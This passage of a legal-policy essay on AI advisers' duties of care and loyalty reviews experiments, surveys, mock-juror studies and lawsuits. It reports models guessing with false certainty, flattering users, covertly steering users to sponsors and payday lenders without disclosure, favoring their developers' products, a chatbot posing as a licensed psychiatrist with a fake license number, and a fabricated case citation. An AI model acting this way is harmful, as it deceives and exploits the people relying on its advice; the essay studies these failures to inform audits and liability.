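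In finance, *FinTrust* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One task had 800 questions that required calculations from long financial documents. The best model, o4-mini, got 64% right, and GPT-4.1 got 63%. Yet GPT-4.1's explanations scored 4.56 out of 5 for how informative they were, so an informative explanation was little guarantee of a correct figure. The study had no human comparison group, and most savers don't need calculations this difficult. Baldinger's finding that users of an investment assistant became better diversified is more relevant to ordinary investors.

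### Answering without knowing

A competent adviser who lacks a document asks for it. Hu and colleagues tested for this with 1,000 financial questions that were missing the numbers needed to answer them. The model was supposed to decline to answer and to state whether it was certain of its response.

| Model | Answered anyway | Share of those answers marked "certain" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 18.4% | 94% |
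| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 82% |
| o4-mini | 21.5% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.7% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.6% | 96% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38.5% | 98% |

Some models guessed twice as often as others, but all of them usually claimed certainty when they guessed. This supports Lo's point about chatbots' confident tone. Developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates are out of date. The test would be easy to repeat on any new model, and a court or regulator could reasonably expect a company to run it before offering financial advice.

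### How the choice of test affects the standard of care

Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians who used a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than physicians who did not, while the model alone did better than both groups. In their own trial, however, members of the public did worse with a language model than with their usual sources.

A court that compared an AI adviser with a reasonable AI system would therefore have to decide how to test them. Suppose System A finds the right condition in 95% of complete written cases and System B in 85%. But System B asks better questions, and its users reach the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 35% for System A's users. If experts tested only on written cases, System B would look substandard, although patients are safer with it.

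The professional standard avoids part of this problem, because drawing out the facts is part of a doctor's or lawyer's job, whereas a test on written cases gives the model those facts. But the standard leaves open who is responsible when the system gives several answers, only one of them right, and the user picks a wrong one. A company would blame the user, but a doctor who listed three possible conditions and left the patient to choose would have trouble making the same argument.

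The results also weaken the case for licensing a model by testing it on thousands of simulated patients. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with language models in place of the human users. The simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results only weakly predicted which cases real people would find difficult. Scores on medical exam questions predicted this no better. A licensing board could still use simulations to find errors cheaply, but it would need a trial with people before concluding that a system is safe for them.

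### Flattery and covert steering

An adviser can also fail a client by agreeing with her. The Washington Examiner op-ed *Your AI sycophant will see you now* describes a study in *Science* by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, who tested 11 AI systems. The systems affirmed users' choices about 50% more often than people did, even when the choices involved deception or harm. Users preferred the flattering answers and said they would use the systems again.

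Noticing flattery may not protect people from it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a donation with a chatbot or another person, or not discuss it at all. Participants rated the chatbots as more sycophantic than the human advisers, but also as more rational and trustworthy. But donations did not differ between the groups, so trust in an adviser doesn't necessarily change what people do.

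The opposite fault is an adviser that pushes its own opinion. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, measured both on 220 contested questions, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They first made each of six models pick a side. In new conversations, they then had a user lean toward one side or the other and ask for help. Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favored the side the tested model had picked. If a is the score when the user agrees with the model and b the score when the user disagrees, then

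model's influence = (a + b) ÷ 2

user's influence = (a − b) ÷ 2

An adviser that only flatters the user scores +4 and −4, so the model's influence is 0 and the user's is 4. An adviser that argues for its own side whatever the user thinks scores +4 both times, so the model's influence is 4 and the user's is 0.

On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly followed the user. Grok 4.6 tended to argue for its own side. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies. All six could argue either side convincingly when asked to, so Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences to training, whether or not the developers intended them.

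Replies rarely disclosed the models' leanings. When the user presented the question as hypothetical, replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time if the model had picked the other side, and 16% of the time if it had picked the same side. Of the critical replies, 85% did not disclose that the model had a view.

Most of these questions have no right answer, so they test respect for the client's values better than they test professional competence. A lawyer should usually accept a client's decision about whether a lawsuit is worth the stress, but should correct the client's mistaken belief that a signed release is worthless. A loyal AI adviser would have to do the same. Instructing it to be less agreeable could make it better at correcting users' mistakes but worse at respecting their decisions.

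### Models told to favor a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (*Ads in AI Chatbots?*, 2026) tested what models do when the company deploying them profits from bad advice. They gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant and encouraged, but did not require, them to favor airlines that paid the company a commission. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a comparable one at little more than half the price.

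Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

In another test, the user had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor. Many models still mentioned a sponsored flight, and on average they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. A rule against lying would therefore not have covered any of this, but a fiduciary's duty of candor would cover the hidden sponsorship. A model can also do well on one part of the duty of loyalty and badly on another. Claude 4.5 Opus was among the most loyal models in the first test, but it almost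 never disclosed the sponsorship when it mentioned a sponsored flight.

The most harmful recommendations came when a user in financial trouble asked for help and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at most 1% of its replies. Every other model tested did so in at least 60%, although the instructions were to promote them only when necessary for the user's benefit.

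Wu and colleagues also varied the commission and the user's wealth, and fitted the models' choices to an equation:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra price ÷ user's wealth) + γ × commission

Here α is the model's general tendency to favor the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the user's cost, and γ, much like λ in the budgeting app, is the weight it gives to the company's commission. Most models responded to the user's cost, but few responded consistently to the size of the commission, perhaps partly because they already favored the sponsor so often that a higher commission could add little. Still, cutting the commission would probably not have made them much more loyal to users, because telling them about a sponsor was enough to change their advice.

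A deployer can't safely assume that a single instruction will make a model loyal to the customer. Many models became more loyal when told to consider only the customer's interests, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time under that instruction.

View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that a richer traveler might reasonably prefer a more expensive airline, and that the experiment shows only that models follow instructions. The first objection is fair, so the payday loans are better evidence of harm. The second is right about the experiment's limits. The experiment does not show that ChatGPT favors advertisers, and Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* describes OpenAI's planned ads as labeled blocks separate from the answer. But a human investment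 adviser whose employer told her to push a bad fund would have her own duty to refuse. Most of these models provided no such safeguard, so the user's protection depends on the deployer's instructions.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%. The OpenAI models mentioned payday lenders in all 200 trials, but the team counted mentions with a keyword search, which would also have included warnings against payday loans. After checking 30 replies, they estimated that this inflated the result by less than 2%. By the 3 ÷ n rule, however, a sample of 30 could not rule out an error rate of about 10%, even if it contained no such errors.

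Some models favor their own developer's products without being told to. In Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling*, coding agents adding AI to a program were free to choose which company's software kit to use. Anthropic's Claude chose Anthropic's more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's nearly always. When told that the other company's product was better, Codex mostly switched and Claude did not. The agents may favor their own developer's product because they know it best. A fiduciary would still have to be careful, because the developer profits from the preference whatever its cause.

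Hu and colleagues found a similar bias in stock picks. They gave models price histories and social media posts about two companies, one whose stock later rose and one whose fell. When the instructions gave the models an ownership tie to the losing company, their picks tended to shift toward it. The models mentioned the tie in 0.5% to 14% of their reasoning. Requiring them to be transparent made their picks worse. Predicting stock prices from posts is a poor test of competence, but the shift is good evidence of a conflict of interest, because the ownership tie was the only thing about the companies that changed.

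### Whether users notice

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether this kind of steering works on people. They asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

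| How the seller promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listing them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listing them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

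The last column shows the average share of each participant's guesses that were right, counting participants who noticed no bias as zero. Only 22% of those who talked to the persuasive chatbot and 15% of those who talked to the covert one noticed any bias.

The labels reduced sales of sponsored books by less than six percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. That is discouraging because US investment law often lets an adviser keep a conflict of interest after disclosing it. But the stakes were low and the sponsored books were no worse on average than the others, so participants had little reason to resist. People might be more careful with a pension. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered a dollar instead of the book, the share of participants keeping their book fell by only about five points in the three persuasion groups.

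Users who suspect a conflict of interest can ask for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. *Just Ask for a Table* found that this short request cut sponsored recommendations from 47% to 1% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for OpenAI's. A deployer could build that step into its product. Users are less likely to think of it themselves, since most of the readers in the book experiment noticed nothing wrong. A table of lenders would also do little for a borrower who should avoid payday loans altogether.

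### Recognizing a breach of duty

Early research asked the simpler question of whether a model could recognize disloyalty in others. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, narrowed more than 18,000 US court opinions mentioning a breach of fiduciary duty to about 500. A language model broke each opinion into steps, recording the circumstances, what someone did, and whether the court viewed it favorably. Other models then predicted the court's view from the circumstances and the action. Always giving the same answer would have been right about half the time. A small OpenAI model from 2020 scored 27%, and two later ones scored 73% and 78%.

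The highest-scoring model had written the answer key, which may have helped it. The key also included some conduct that the plaintiffs had only alleged. Nay called the results provisional and planned to have paralegals check the data.

Later benchmarks drew on the professions' own rules. *TRIDENT* (2025), for example, uses codes of conduct in medicine, law and finance to write requests that a professional should refuse. Refusal is always the right answer, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score but be useless as an adviser. The sponsorship experiments are more informative because they test how a model behaves while helping a user.

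A model that can recognize a breach will not necessarily act loyally. The model that scored 78% on Nay's test was from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, as was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mentioned payday lenders to all 100 struggling users in *Just Ask for a Table*.

### What an audit can test

The duty of loyalty suits experiments well, because an auditor can change the adviser's interest and keep everything else the same, for example by switching the budgeting app's commission from Fund A to Fund B. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ between the two sets of recommendations, the auditor needs roughly

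n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ δ²

conversations in each condition, where p is the average rate at which the app recommends Fund A. If p is 50%, a difference of 30 percentage points takes about 45 conversations, and a difference of three points takes about 4,400. That many test customers would be expensive to send to human advisers, but not to a chatbot.

An auditor can test candor in a similar way, by checking whether the system discloses a sponsor. Auditors can also test some parts of the duty of care, such as whether the system warns a user about an allergy mentioned earlier or declines to advise when it lacks information. Testing whether users understand the advice takes longer and costs more because it requires human participants.

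Compliance with other duties is hard to judge from a model's answers. An auditor cannot learn from a conversation whether the company sells the user's medical history, investigates patterns of harm or tuned the model to increase revenue. The auditor would need access to records and staff, which SEC examiners have at a robo-adviser. Even the model's leanings may not show in its advice. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave almost equally noncommittal advice on public policy, but when Pradhan and colleagues forced them to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Sonnet on 4%.

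The company's own measurements may not help either. *TourMart* (2026), which proposes an audit for AI travel agents, points out that companies usually test a new version by counting bookings. A message that steers a traveler to a worse hotel for the commission can raise bookings as much as one that finds a better hotel.

Audits can also mislead. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that models adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking, so a standard questionnaire partly measures the model's prediction of what an auditor wants to hear. Auditors can reduce this problem by writing like ordinary users. Small technical choices can also distort results. The first attempt at the replication in *Just Ask for a Table* produced a wrong figure of 4.7% for the rate of sponsored recommendations because the grading model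 had too little room to finish its work. Publishing the code and full conversations would let the company and its critics check for such errors.

### From an audit to one client's case

An audit estimates how often a system fails, while a court has to decide whether the system failed a particular client and whether that failure caused her loss. The system may have failed her even if it passed the audit, and a failed audit does not prove that the fault cost any particular user money.

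The book experiment illustrates the difficulty. With the persuasive chatbot, 61.2% of readers chose a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% when the chatbot only listed those books first. If persuasion never put anyone off a sponsored book, the share of sponsored choices that it caused was

(61.2 − 26.8) ÷ 61.2 ≈ 56%

Civil courts usually ask whether a breach more likely than not caused the loss, so on these figures alone a typical buyer would narrowly succeed. For the chatbot that hid its intentions, the share is only about 34%, so the buyer would fail. Covert steering would therefore be harder both to notice and to prove, which is a good reason to keep the fiduciary rule that a disloyal adviser can be made to give up its profit even if the client proves no loss.

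Chat logs could provide better evidence than averages. An expert could run the client's own conversation 1,000 times with the sponsor's instructions and 1,000 times without them, then compare the recommendations. This test is impossible with a human adviser, but it requires the same version of the model and the deployer's original instructions. In *Just Ask for a Table*, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time, well below the roughly 71% implied by the original study, possibly because OpenAI had updated the model in between. Unless the law requires companies to keep old versions and instructions, a client who sues two years later may be unable to run the test.

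## Surveys of users and mock-juror experiments

An expert can rerun a client's conversation to show what the system did, but not whether the client was reasonable to rely on it. How many people ask AI about their health, money and legal disputes and then act on the answers is relevant to that question, because it shows what people ordinarily do. Jurors' opinions also matter because jurors help decide whether an adviser pays for a mistake. Even when a case settles, both sides bargain based on what a jury would probably do.

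### How many people ask, and what they do next

Independent polls have found similar rates of AI use for health advice. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, surveyed 1,343 US adults in February and March, and 32% said they had turned to AI in the past year for information or advice about their physical or mental health. In YouGov's *AI Usage*, an April survey of 1,082 US citizens, 30% had at some point used AI to "get health advice". West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports a figure of one in four from a Gallup survey of 5,660 adults in late 2025.

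In KFF's poll, 19% of all adults had asked AI to explain a test result, diagnosis or something similar, and 13% had uploaded personal medical information such as a doctor's notes. These people were probably using AI as an adviser, though some other uses are no more personal than reading an encyclopedia.

Many users also see a professional. In KFF's poll, 58% of those who asked AI about their physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who asked about their mental health followed up with a mental health professional. West Health reports that 84% of recent users saw a provider. The figures may differ because KFF asked about visits after the AI's answer, while more than half of West Health's recent users had used AI for research after seeing a doctor.

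More worryingly, 14% of recent AI users in West Health's survey skipped a provider they would otherwise have seen because of what the AI told them. West Health projects this to 14 million Americans, but 14% of the 66 million users it reports would be about 9 million. Some of these users presumably avoided an unnecessary visit, but the survey doesn't show how many needed one.

Financial advice from AI is less common. Semafor's *Americans turning to AI for financial advice but confidence low, poll shows* (2026) reports that about 20% of Americans had recently used it in a poll by Gallup and Edward Jones, a firm that sells advice from human advisers. Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* found in March that 25% of 1,000 adults had used AI for their finances in some way. Only 9% had used what they learned to make a decision about saving, budgeting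 or spending, and 5% to make a specific investment.

The best survey on legal questions is JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, a British study of 3,287 people, of whom 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the past two years. Among those with a dispute, 16.3% had used a chatbot for "help, information, or advice" about it. Only 6% of the chatbot users relied on it alone, and on average they used 3.7 sources, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. But they were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9%, against 44.6%). Chatbots may have replaced solicitors for some users, or people who couldn't get a solicitor may have turned to chatbots. Some users who already had lawyers asked the chatbot, as Dela Torre did, whether the lawyer was treating them properly.

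Kalish cites two US studies in which detection software flagged AI-generated writing in more than 18% of court filings by people without lawyers. The software makes mistakes, but these studies at least examined what people filed instead of asking them about it.

Company polls tend to produce much higher numbers. Rev, which sells transcription services to lawyers, reports in its *Survey* that 65% of Americans have used a chatbot for legal purposes. IBTimes UK cites an Intuit Credit Karma poll in which 66% of people who already used generative AI had asked AI for financial advice.

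### Trust and action

People often act on sources they say they don't trust. In the Gallup poll, 79% of adults had at least some confidence in financial advisers, while fewer than a third had at least some confidence in AI. Yet The Commercial Record (2026) reports that only about a third of those who sought financial advice went to a professional, and 73% relied on their own internet research. Only 4% of recent AI users in the West Health survey strongly trusted the accuracy of its health information, a smaller share than skipped a visit because of it. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, by contrast, people trusted AI advisers more than human ones but gave no differently. Polls about trust are therefore not enough for a company to disprove reliance or for a client to prove it.

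Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, measured reliance directly. They asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. The participants then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, one aggressive and one conservative, and could revise their choices. If 0 stands for the conservative portfolio and 1 for the aggressive one, then

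pass-through = average final position after aggressive advice − average final position after conservative advice

The pass-through was about 0.37, where 1 would mean that the difference in advice carried over completely into people's choices. So if one recommendation would leave a saver $10,000 worse off than the other, the average user would lose about $3,700 by receiving it. Most people (81%) revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved toward the advice, on average about halfway.

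Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference. Explanations may matter more when they are bad, since *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a poor justification. The pension experiment used advice from 2024 models and put no real savings at stake, but it is still better evidence of reliance than a survey. Its results may also complicate damages, because a client who followed only half of a bad recommendation can't blame the adviser for the whole loss.

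### What people go without

Many people who consult AI have no easy way to consult anyone better. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the US, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems.

In medicine, 19% of the AI users in KFF's poll gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for using it, and 18% had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, including 38% of users under 30. West Health found that 32% of recent users earning less than $24,000 a year used AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. Unmet need for financial advice is harder to measure because the two-thirds of advice-seekers who did not use a professional include both people who couldn't afford one and people who didn't want one.

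People who can't get professional help may have no alternative to an AI adviser, which is why opponents of liability worry about access. These users also have the most to lose from a mistake, because they have no doctor or lawyer to catch it.

The public is wary of letting AI tools give expert advice. When YouGov asked what publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do, 45% opposed personalized legal advice and 27% supported it. For definitive diagnoses or treatment plans, 59% were opposed and 18% in favor, and 54% opposed even medical information that stops short of a definitive diagnosis. Opinion on investment advice was closer, with 39% in favor and 34% opposed.

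### Whether models give disclaimers and users heed them

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) is the source for the steep fall in medical disclaimers that Etkin and Joralemon report. The study put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The 26% figure for 2022 is for one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included a disclaimer in 81% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety. By 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none.

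Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one. They did not count advice to see a doctor, which remains common. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, gave four models 227 real patients' questions, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the patient should consult a professional. The referrals were more explicit in more urgent cases. However, all the patients had undiagnosed symptoms, so a referral was the obvious advice. GPT-4o, one of the four models, also graded the answers, including its own. Still, a referral probably helps a patient more than a statement that the chatbot is not a doctor, although it is weaker evidence that the company never undertook to advise the patient.

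Warnings seem to change what people think of a chatbot more than they change its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner identifying the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less, but did not reliably make them less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. The data can't rule out a small effect, and people may heed a warning more when they are asking about a drug or a lawsuit than about a quarrel with a friend.

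Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, tested notices such as "This is general information, not medical advice" and found that their placement made no significant difference. The evidence is weak because the study used a convenience sample of 52 participants. The study does illustrate a problem with asking people whether a disclaimer influenced them, since those who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, barely lower than the 3.23 to 3.40 from those who saw one.

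Some users also misunderstand their legal protection and apparently don't know that they might have to bear the losses from an AI's mistake. In July the UK's financial regulator surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who invested or were considering it. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* reports that 73% knew AI could be inaccurate, but 44% wrongly believed that regulation covers AI-generated financial information, and 32% expected compensation from the official schemes if AI advice turned out badly.

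### Jurors and the doctor who overrules AI

Some legal scholars feared that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual advice from AI, because courts favor standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* with a representative sample of 2,000 US adults. They later excluded about a third of the sample, mostly for failing comprehension checks. Participants read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

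In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the US and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts appointed by judges.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's recommendation | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
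|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Other dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Other dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article gives the 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint.)

In the 2020 experiment, the AI's agreement raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. Potential jurors gave more weight to the AI's recommendation than to ordinary medical practice. Tacconelli and colleagues present their US results as a successful replication. The pattern is the same, but the AI's agreement raised ratings by only 0.42 points. Attitudes may have changed in three years, or the two survey companies may have recruited different kinds of people.

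Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants. The study's lead author warned that missing something AI has found could be legally worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 mock jurors. In the case they judged, AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it. The share fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand, although the extra reading didn't help the patient because both readings led to the same wrong conclusion.

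Real trials differ from these experiments in ways that could change the results. The participants read a short summary and decided alone, without hearing opposing experts. Juries also tend to reach the verdict that most of their members favored at the start, so a 75% share among individuals could mean a much higher chance of losing at trial. The defendant was always a doctor, so the experiments don't show how jurors would treat a company whose chatbot gave the same bad advice directly to a patient.

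Professionals have an incentive to agree with the AI, or at least to be careful about overruling it. This gives doctors a new reason to practice defensive medicine. A radiologist who is nearly sure that a flag is a false alarm can order another scan to be safe. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, told Penn State that patients then face anxiety, discomfort and unnecessary tests.

The same incentive applies when the AI misses something. In the team's earlier work, mock jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for an error if the AI had made it too. That lowers the doctor's q, the share of the harm the doctor bears as liability. Unless the developer or deployer pays more, the patient may recover less when both the doctor and the AI are wrong than when only the doctor is. The incentive could also weaken the human review that regulators in Utah and England rely on, because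 a reviewer who approves the AI's recommendation has an excuse if it proves wrong. High agreement rates like those in Utah's pilot may then partly reflect reviewers' caution about disagreeing with the AI.

Mock jurors who knew the AI's error rate were more lenient toward radiologists. Developers could therefore make it legally safer for doctors to disagree with their systems by publishing those systems' error rates.

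## Court cases over AI advice

Real juries have had little opportunity to judge AI advice. In *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a survey of court records published on an app company's website, Moen (2026) reports that as of October 25, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. The cases so far are mainly useful for comparing the legal theories people have tried.

| Case | Who is suing | Main legal theory | Latest known status |
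|---|---|---|---|
| Nippon Life v. OpenAI | The user's opponent in court | Interference with a contract, abuse of process, unlicensed practice of law | Motion to dismiss undecided in October 2026 |
| Pennsylvania v. Character.AI | A state licensing authority | Unlicensed practice of medicine | Injunction requested in May 2026; company in bankruptcy by October |
| Garcia v. Character.AI | A user's mother | Product liability and negligence | Survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025, then settled |
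| Eight state suits against OpenAI | Attorneys general | Consumer deception | Filed in October 2026 |

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The complaint by Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) gives a fuller history of Graciela Dela Torre's dispute. She had disability coverage through her employer, Nippon Express USA. The insurer approved her claim for hand and elbow conditions in 2019 and stopped paying in 2021, so she sued and later settled. On January 3, 2025, she wrote to her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the settlement because of errors and missing documents. He replied four days later, and she uploaded that reply to ChatGPT.

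According to the complaint, ChatGPT then drafted a motion arguing, among other things, that her own lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. For that argument, the motion relied on a federal rule about misconduct by an opposing party, a mistake that a competent lawyer would probably have caught. The judge denied the motion in February 2025, finding that she merely had "second thoughts" about the settlement.

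She filed 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices or statements in that case. She then added Nippon to a second lawsuit, where she made dozens more requests. One of them cited *Carr v. Gateway*, a decision that does not exist. ChatGPT summarized the case when Nippon asked about it. Nippon says ChatGPT helped draft all these filings, but part of its evidence is that their phrasing and scales-of-justice icons resemble ChatGPT's.

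Nippon sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on March 4, 2026. It claims OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break her settlement, aided her abuse of the court process, and practiced law without a license. It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois. The punitive damages would be about 33 times those costs, far above the ratio the Supreme Court normally allows.

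The first two claims depend on what OpenAI knew and intended. In its May motion to dismiss, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT only predicts text and can't have the knowledge or intent these claims require. According to Kalish, Nippon replied that OpenAI is the defendant, that it showed its intent in how it trained the model, and that it monitored users' chats. Nippon also cites a paper's argument that AI agents show signs of intent such as persistence and adaptation. OpenAI answers that persistence is not enough and that the system would have to desire the result.

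Training a model to keep users engaged is very different from intending to break one woman's settlement. The dates in Nippon's complaint also weaken its claim, because Dela Torre told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the case before she asked ChatGPT about it.

The claim of unlicensed practice doesn't require an intent to harm Nippon. Illinois courts count preparing court papers and giving legal advice as practicing law, both of which ChatGPT allegedly did. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. But that defense applies only to the software, and Nippon is suing the company. The 1917 Illinois law against corporations selling legal services seems to fit the facts best, but Nippon relied on an older statute that, according to Kalish, legislators wrote for unlicensed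 individuals.

OpenAI's argument from Dela Torre's right to represent herself is stronger. OpenAI says she was free to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her own cases was responsible for deciding whether her arguments were appropriate. But ChatGPT allegedly chose the arguments and tailored them to her settlement, rather than only helping her write them. The judge hearing OpenAI's motion had not ruled when Kalish wrote on October 9.

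Even a complete victory for Nippon would not establish that OpenAI owed Dela Torre anything. Nippon, her opponent, objects that ChatGPT helped her too much. Her own complaint would be that ChatGPT misled her about her chances and led her to lose a lawyer who was right about them. If Nippon wins, OpenAI's safest response might be to stop ChatGPT from drafting motions for people without lawyers, including those with good claims.

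### Chatbots that claimed to be doctors

Pennsylvania's suit also relies on a licensing law, but the plaintiff is the authority that issues the licenses. Character.AI lets users create chatbots with chosen personalities. In the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator describes searching the site for "psychiatry" and finding a character called Emilie. He told it that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie suggested an assessment, said that as a doctor it could judge whether medication might help, and gave him an invalid Pennsylvania license number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April.

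Pennsylvania filed its petition on May 1, 2026. State law lets a court stop unlicensed medical practice without evidence that anyone was hurt, so the state, unlike an injured user, doesn't have to show that anyone relied on Emilie or lost anything. But the petition seeks to stop the practice, not to compensate people who followed Emilie's advice.

Character.AI argues that its characters are fictional and that users create them, Particle News reports. A user created Emilie, according to the law firm Dechert, and may well have given the character its profession. The license number is harder to attribute to the user, because the company's model produced it in reply to the investigator's question. Federal law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, but that protection is poorly suited to text that a company's own system generates.

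The case may have little effect on the most popular AI advisers. *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (White, 2026) describes a test in which characters on five other companion and role-playing sites gave reporters false license numbers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed. But a chatbot can state that it has no license and still interpret someone's blood test. Pennsylvania's statute forbids practicing medicine without a license as well as pretending to be licensed, but the petition focuses on the pretending, so the state could win without a ruling on whether an openly unlicensed chatbot can legally give medical advice.

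Character.AI's bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits against the company, but federal law lets states go on enforcing their public safety rules, so Pennsylvania could probably still get its injunction. *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, warns that a sale of the company or its assets could threaten users' privacy. People who told Emilie about their depression may have expected a psychiatrist's confidentiality, but a buyer might acquire those conversations.

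### A chatbot as a defective product

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. She alleged he had become dependent on its characters, some of which presented themselves as therapists. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. Conway let the product liability claims proceed insofar as they concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the characters' output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

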